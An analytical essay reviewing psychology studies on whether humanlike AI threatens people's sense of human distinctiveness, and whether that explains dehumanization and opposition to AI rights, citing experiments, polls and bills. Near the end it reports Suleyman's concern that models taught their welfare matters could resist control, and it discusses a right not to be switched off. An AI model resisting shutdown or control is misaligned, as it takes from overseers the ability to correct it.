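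In the third experiment, unlike in the photograph studies, the researchers tried to change the sense of threat directly. All 330 participants read about progress in robots' agency. Half then read that this behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and the others read that it was not, because robots produce it by fundamentally different mechanisms. The groups then differed widely on distinctiveness threat (5.66 versus 4.02), but the effect on the ratings for agency was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The texts also changed what people believed about robots, so even this small effect may not be due to threat.

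The rating scale is a bigger problem. Participants had to place each ability between robots and humans. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans well has a good reason to move planning towards the robot end, even if she thinks it matters as much to being human as before. Santoro and Monin's finding instead concerns how essential a trait is to being human, so the apparent conflict between the papers may come partly from differences in wording.

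Social identity theory can accommodate both shifts, perhaps too easily. Groups that lose a comparison can change its terms, which psychologists call social creativity. Students at a school that always loses at football may decide that football is unimportant, or that their orchestra matters more. People could likewise play down agency, play up emotion, or do both.

So far each line of research has found only half of this pattern. Earlier studies, including Santoro and Monin's, found no drop in the importance of traits that machines share, and the BMC experiments found no rise in the importance of experience. The BMC researchers suggest that the earlier studies used abilities, such as computation, that people already rated low. They also suggest that their own participants rated experience high throughout because both groups had been thinking about robots. These explanations are reasonable,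 but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. They could have tested the second explanation in their first experiment, which had a group that read nothing about robots, if they had included questions about experience.

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference abstract, summarises ten studies of zero-sum beliefs, the view that whatever AI gains humans lose. According to Wang, such beliefs cause aversion to AI by heightening the threat to human identity. People respond with further defences, denying that the AI is competent or refusing to identify with it. The effect is stronger when the AI is superior and when humans and AI share the task, and weaker when the task is dangerous. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it carries less weight than the experiments above.

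If a theory allows people to deny a machine's ability, concede the ability but devalue it, or praise some other trait instead, it could explain any result. To make it testable, researchers would have to predict who will respond in which way. They might predict, for instance, that people deny an ability while the evidence for it is doubtful and devalue it once the evidence is overwhelming. They should also check whether these defences work. If people devalue agency to restore the boundary between humans and machines, they should feel less threatened afterwards.

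### Seeing people as machines

Research on dehumanization describes a response that is harder to reconcile with the threat explanation, because people end up thinking less of humans. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of the two-legged robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support grim working conditions (3.04 versus 2.64 out of 7), such as meal-replacement shakes for factory staff and dormitories of tiny capsules.

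The title of a London School of Economics summary of this research, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, goes further than this experiment's findings. Even the people who saw the dancing robot mostly opposed the conditions, and nobody mistreated anyone. In another of the studies, which came closer to measuring behaviour, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for treating employees badly.

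Kim and McGill explain the effect by assimilation, in which a vivid example pulls people's judgement of a whole category towards itself. After thinking about a politician in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less. Someone who sees feelings in a robot starts to take it into account when judging what humans are like. She still credits it with much less mind than a person, so her opinion of people falls.

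Their second study, with 451 participants, supports this account over one based on threat. Seeing the robot dance again made people dehumanize others more, and adjusting for how threatened they felt did not remove the pattern. But when the robot was described as having X-ray and infrared vision, seeing it dance made people dehumanize others less. A robot with superhuman senses is apparently too unlike people to change their view of humans in the same way.

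Distinctiveness threat gives people a motive to rank humans above machines, so it should not make them see humans as more machinelike. If dehumanization also counted as a reaction to threat, the hypothesis would be confirmed whether people's regard for humanity rose or fell. It seems better to use the hypothesis to explain how people re-rank human traits, if it can, and to use assimilation to explain dehumanization.

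### The case of mathematics

Recent mathematics is a case where these ideas make definite predictions. In 2026, AI systems proved previously open results in mathematics, which until recently only humans could do. Suppose a newspaper reports one such proof and adds that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has accepted it.

After reading about the proof, people should rate abstract reasoning as less essential to being human if the BMC researchers are right, and warmth or humour as more essential if Santoro and Monin are right. Readers would find it hard to deny the AI's competence once a computer had checked the proof, though they could still insist that the AI understood nothing. Kim and McGill's account predicts no dehumanization, because they attribute it to a machine's apparent emotional capacities, and a proof displays none.

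It is less clear that the public would feel threatened. Most people have never proved a theorem, and they could give up mathematics as a mark of humanity as easily as they gave up chess in Kaplan's example. A professional mathematician has more to lose, but her distress could be mainly about her career or about mathematicians as a group, rather than about humanity. It would be more useful to compare people outside the field who regard reason as the essence of being human with those who don't. Neither group's jobs depend on proving theorems, so if only the first group were troubled, realistic threat would be a poor explanation.

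### Jobs, safety and control

Realistic threat is the simplest rival explanation, and the robot experiments support it somewhat better. In all four groups that Yogeeswaran and colleagues studied, it scored higher than identity threat. It also had a stronger negative correlation with support for robotics research (−.45, against −.30 for identity threat), which accounts for about 20% of the variation in support, against 9%. The two threats correlated with each other at .65, so these percentages overlap and can't be added.

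The 2026 experiments give more support to identity threat. The AI label on the basketball video raised it without detectably raising realistic threat. Cui and colleagues had participants read either an alarming news article about the dangers that robots pose to jobs and safety or a reassuring one. Perceived realistic threat was higher after the alarming article (4.24 versus 3.15), but willingness to cooperate with the imagined robot was no lower. But the participants were judging a hypothetical teammate, and willingness to cooperate may not reflect support for restrictions. Fear for her job could lead an employee both to cooperate with an AI system and to vote to restrict it.

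The outcomes studied differ so much that both explanations may be partly right. Realistic threat seems more relevant to what people want governments to fund or forbid, and identity threat to how they feel about a particular humanlike machine. That distinction is based on a handful of experiments, and only the older robot experiments measured support for a policy.

None of these experiments can show how much public worry is about jobs, safety or control and how much is about human identity. In the basketball experiment, realistic threat averaged 3.73 and identity threat 3.90, but participants were rating statements that the researchers had written. Someone who had never thought about human uniqueness could still agree that AI threatens it. Asking people to explain in their own words why AI worries them would be a better guide, if the researchers sorted the answers finely enough. For example,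 a parent who writes that AI will stop children from learning to think may fear for the children's prospects, for their independence or for something the parent regards as essentially human.

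## Does it explain resistance to AI rights?

A person can feel uneasy about AI without having any opinion on how people should treat it. AI rights are protections that AI systems would hold themselves, from a ban on cruelty to legal personhood. To explain opposition to them, the distinctiveness hypothesis needs a longer argument:

1. Rights mark who belongs to a protected group, and the fullest rights mark who counts as human.
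2. AI that looks, talks or reasons like a person blurs the boundary of that group.
3. People who feel threatened by this want to restore the boundary.
4. Refusing rights to AI restores it, because the law still separates humans from machines when appearance and ability no longer do.

The results with robot photographs support the claim that humanlike robots blur the boundary between humans and machines, at least when the resemblance is physical. The evidence that people then try to restore that boundary is weaker, because threat accounted for little of the shift in how people rated agency in the BMC Psychology experiments.

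The claim that rights mark membership is an assumption, and it fits some rights better than others. Laws against cruelty protect dogs without implying that dogs are human. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites an essay by Judge Katherine Forrest, who suggests that evidence of sentience (the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain) might force the law to consider giving an AI either human-like rights or animal-like protections. Someone who wants to keep humans distinct from AI has a reason to oppose the human-like rights, but much less reason to oppose the animal-like protections.

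The argument also holds only if refusing AI rights reduces people's sense of distinctiveness threat. A researcher could test this by letting people vote on a proposal for AI rights and measuring the threat they feel before and after. The main experiments on AI's moral standing have tested the simpler question of whether people care more or less about an AI as it becomes more humanlike.

### Harming a humanlike machine

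If people feel threatened by AI that resembles humans, and that makes them withhold protection, then more humanlike AI would receive less moral consideration, meaning that people would be less willing to treat its interests as mattering for their own sake. Research on animals, however, has found that people tend to extend moral concern to animals they see as similar to humans.

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 Americans pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and asked which being it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The features in the descriptions varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a being's chance of being chosen. The table compares having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all, and having a body with having none.

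| Feature | Rise in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
| Robot-like body | 6.6 |

A humanlike body raised moral consideration more than twice as much as a robot-like one, and conscience and emotion, which many people regard as especially human, raised it most. The simple version of the threat explanation predicts the opposite. The researchers also asked 20 other people to explain their choices, and almost half mentioned features that made the AI seem more human.

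In Ladak and colleagues' study, four of the five features that most affected how much people cared about an AI concerned how it behaves towards people. The researchers suggest that people see AI as a danger to their resources, identity and survival, and so care about it only if it shows good intentions. They did not measure threat, however, and people might favour well-intentioned AIs without feeling threatened by AI. People also mind more about harm to a kind neighbour than to a cruel one, even if they don't feel threatened by neighbours in general.

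The experiment's results are compatible with resistance to AI rights. Participants had to pick one being from each pair, so even a person who thinks nobody can wrong a machine would have given 13 answers. Someone might also think it wrong to smash a gentle android but oppose letting it own a house.

### Sentience and autonomy

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated autonomy from sentience, two abilities that stories about AI usually combine. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. When a cool breeze came in, it stopped its calculations and read about wind instead. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated statements about AI in general, for example that AIs deserve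 respect.

The researchers conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy raised perceived threat more. The finding on moral consideration comes from the last two experiments, which varied both abilities. In the experiments that varied only one ability, autonomy had slightly larger effects on the two measures of moral consideration (0.44 and 0.33 standard deviations) than sentience did (0.24 and 0.26). In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, each ability accounted for only 1 or 2% of the variation in moral consideration. Autonomy accounted for 0.3% of the variation in perceived threat, and sentience had no detectable effect on perceived threat.

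The threat score averages three questions about whether AI may be harmful, for instance to future generations, and does not measure identity threat separately. A person could agree that AI may be harmful while thinking of unemployment, war or what makes humans special, and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the score combines these worries. The experiments therefore can't show whether an AI that feels threatens people's sense of human distinctiveness more than one that acts independently.

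The experiments show that threat and moral consideration can rise together, since autonomy increased both. If feeling threatened makes people withhold moral consideration, that effect was too weak here to offset whatever made them grant more. Support for banning advanced AI did not rise and fall with threat either. Autonomy never changed it, while sentience raised it in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the largest.

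### Threat against prejudice

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) reports a survey of 300 Americans that scored identity threat separately and also measured substratism, or prejudice against beings because they are not biological. The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of .48 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor tend to be 0.48 standard deviations higher on the outcome, after adjusting for other attitudes. "Moral exclusion" means denying that considerations such as fairness apply to AI.

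| Predictor | Moral exclusion of AI | Mind attributed to future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity threat | .01 | .13 |
| Realistic threat | .06 | −.10 |
| Perceived overlap between humans and AI | −.15 | .18 |
| Substratism | .48 | −.30 |
| Belief that technology can have a spirit | −.38 | .28 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | −.36 | .30 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −.29 | .19 |

Neither kind of threat predicted moral exclusion. People who saw more overlap between humans and AI excluded AI less, which again contradicts the simple version. People who felt more identity threat attributed slightly more mind to future AI, though this link was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

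These near-zero coefficients are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they appear. Answers to the three identity-threat questions were only weakly related (their reliability was .50, and researchers usually want at least .70), and an unreliable measure tends to hide real relationships. The analysis also adjusted for substratism. If threat increases this prejudice and the prejudice leads people to exclude AI, that adjustment would remove the effect the hypothesis predicts. Pauketat and Anthis also found signs that identity threat has a curved relationship with moral exclusion and with support for AI rights, but no clear pattern.

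Substratism's large coefficient also needs to be interpreted with caution, because one of the questions used to measure substratism is whether "artificial beings always count for less than humans". That is close to a direct question about moral exclusion.

### Born or built

Prejudice against non-biological beings could be a way of defending the boundary between humans and machines. Once a machine matches people in looks and conversation, its origin is one of the few differences left. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to robots that nobody could tell from humans. In one experiment, they showed 201 people a photograph of a woman working in a health shop, describing her as either a human or such a robot. Participants gave the supposed robot 1.72 out of 10 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, and the human 7.01. Those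 who saw the worker as less of a living organism also gave lower ratings for these qualities.

De Freitas and colleagues treat this as bias in favour of one's own species. But participants could reasonably doubt that the robots were conscious. The description called them indistinguishable from humans "in every way", but its examples were all outward ones: looks, movement, conversation and work.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the stepwise argument. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then saw a picture of the android Erica. Those who heard that robots could have minds thought such robots blurred the line between humans and machines more (5.06 versus 4.08 out of 10). But they were more comfortable with the idea of a shop staffed by robots (5.11 versus 3.88) and more interested in having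 a robot companion (3.50 versus 1.87). They were no more worried about jobs or safety.

Distinctiveness threat and acceptance therefore rose together. The researchers infer that people's liking for robots with minds outweighs the threat. But a single question measured the threat, so participants may have noticed the blurred boundary without minding it. Neither interpretation supports the claim that a blurred boundary leads to rejection, though comfort with robots in a shop is quite different from support for robot rights. Participants also chose where the researchers would donate a dollar. Half of those who heard the case for robot minds chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots over an organisation opposed to humanlike robots, compared with 40% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

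The paper's last experiment, with 519 people, suggests a different motive for withholding moral consideration. Everyone read about robots indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots would work in radioactive mines and die early from the damage. Moral concern for the robots averaged 35 out of 100 in this group, compared with 51 among people who read nothing about the robots' work and 49 among those who read that the robots wore out naturally. People who read about the mines also thought the robots were less able to understand harm.

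The robots were equally humanlike in all three groups, so resemblance can't explain the drop. De Freitas and colleagues compare the drop to how meat eaters play down the minds of animals. Giving robots rights would make it harder to send them into the mine, and it is easier to deny a right to something that supposedly can't understand its own injury.

### What the public supports

In a nationally representative 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect", but only 38% favoured legal rights for them. This gap would make sense if people were willing to treat AIs kindly but reluctant to share the status that rights confer. It would make equal sense if people readily agree to respect because it requires nothing of them.

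In a newer wave of the same survey, from late 2024, 66% of Americans would ban the development of sentient AI, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). Such a ban would keep humans distinct from machines, but someone who fears that sentient AIs would suffer has just as good a reason to support it. The researchers also surveyed users of Prolific, the website that supplied participants for all the studies of moral consideration above. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI than the national sample and saw less risk in it. Comparisons between groups in those earlier studies may still hold for the wider public, but the average scores probably don't.

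A more recent poll, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (September 2025), asked directly about rights, but only among 353 Americans who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. Fewer than half favored rights for AI, with 38% saying that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights and 8% saying that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans. Another 34% opposed any legal rights for AI, and 20% were unsure.

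### The reasons opponents give

People who argue publicly against AI rights have their own reasons, including that AI feels nothing. The commentator Daniel McCarthy, in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* (2026), argues that nobody can be cruel to a toaster or a computer program, because inanimate objects don't feel pain.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* that developers should avoid making AI seem like a person. He expects that companies will be able to build AI that seems conscious but isn't, and he worries that many people will believe it is conscious and campaign for AI rights or even citizenship. His concern is this mistaken belief, whereas Ferrari and colleagues gave roboticists similar advice because they feared that people would feel less distinct from machines.

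In the Corion experiments, telling people that an AI is sentient made a small difference, which suggests that consciousness is a real consideration for at least some of them. If "it isn't conscious" were only an excuse for guarding the boundary between humans and AI, they would have found another excuse and the information should have made no difference.

According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), advocates and sceptics of moral status for AI largely agree that sentience is the main question but disagree about whether AI has it or could have it. *Artificial Persons* argues that personhood matters more than sentience for these systems, in which case showing that an AI lacks sentience would not settle whether it has moral status.

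Another reason to oppose AI rights is to keep someone accountable for the harm AI does. House Bill 469, which Ohio legislators introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from legal personhood and hold their owners and users responsible for such harm. The declaration would stand whatever scientists later discovered, which does look like defending the line between humans and AI for its own sake. But the bill would also stop a company from blaming its software in court, and a legislator could want that without caring what makes humans special.

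Concern for accountability has also been a reason to consider legal personhood for robots. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* recounts that the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The aim was to let victims claim compensation even when they could not trace the harm to a particular human's fault. Personhood could help or hurt victims, depending on whether the robot had money or insurance and whether its owner could use the robot's legal status to avoid liability.

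Utah's House Bill 249, from 2024, forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI and other nonhuman things, including bodies of water, land, plants and animals. The hypothesis would predict this separation of humans from nonhumans, but lakes don't resemble humans, so resemblance can't be why the bill excludes them.

Suleyman has since also argued that AI models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". This is a realistic threat, and it would apply equally to a system with nothing humanlike about it. The argument counts more against a right not to be switched off, which would directly limit human control, than against a rule against tormenting a chatbot for fun. Such a rule would restrict only the user,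 unless, as Suleyman fears, models learned from it that they had interests to defend.

### Causes and reasons

If researchers found that distinctiveness threat lies behind most opposition to AI rights, that would not make AI any more conscious or any easier to control. Someone who insists that chatbots feel nothing because he can't bear the thought of a machine with feelings may still be right. Rejecting his belief merely because of where it came from would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

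The cause of an opinion can still affect how much weight other people should give it. If this man would deny that machines are conscious whatever the evidence, his denial is no evidence about machines. Likewise, if a shared discomfort produced the majority's answers in a poll, the poll is poor evidence either way, and people have to judge the arguments about consciousness, liability and control on their merits.

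Supporters' views have psychological causes too. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, science fiction fans and people with warm feelings towards AI were less inclined to exclude it from moral concern. Ladak and colleagues mention users of the companion chatbot Replika who felt guilty about its "death" when they deleted the app. In their own experiment, participants also gave an AI more moral consideration when it had a humanlike body. But a realistic face is no evidence that an AI can suffer, so it is a poor reason either to protect an android or to refuse to, even if the android does deserve protection.
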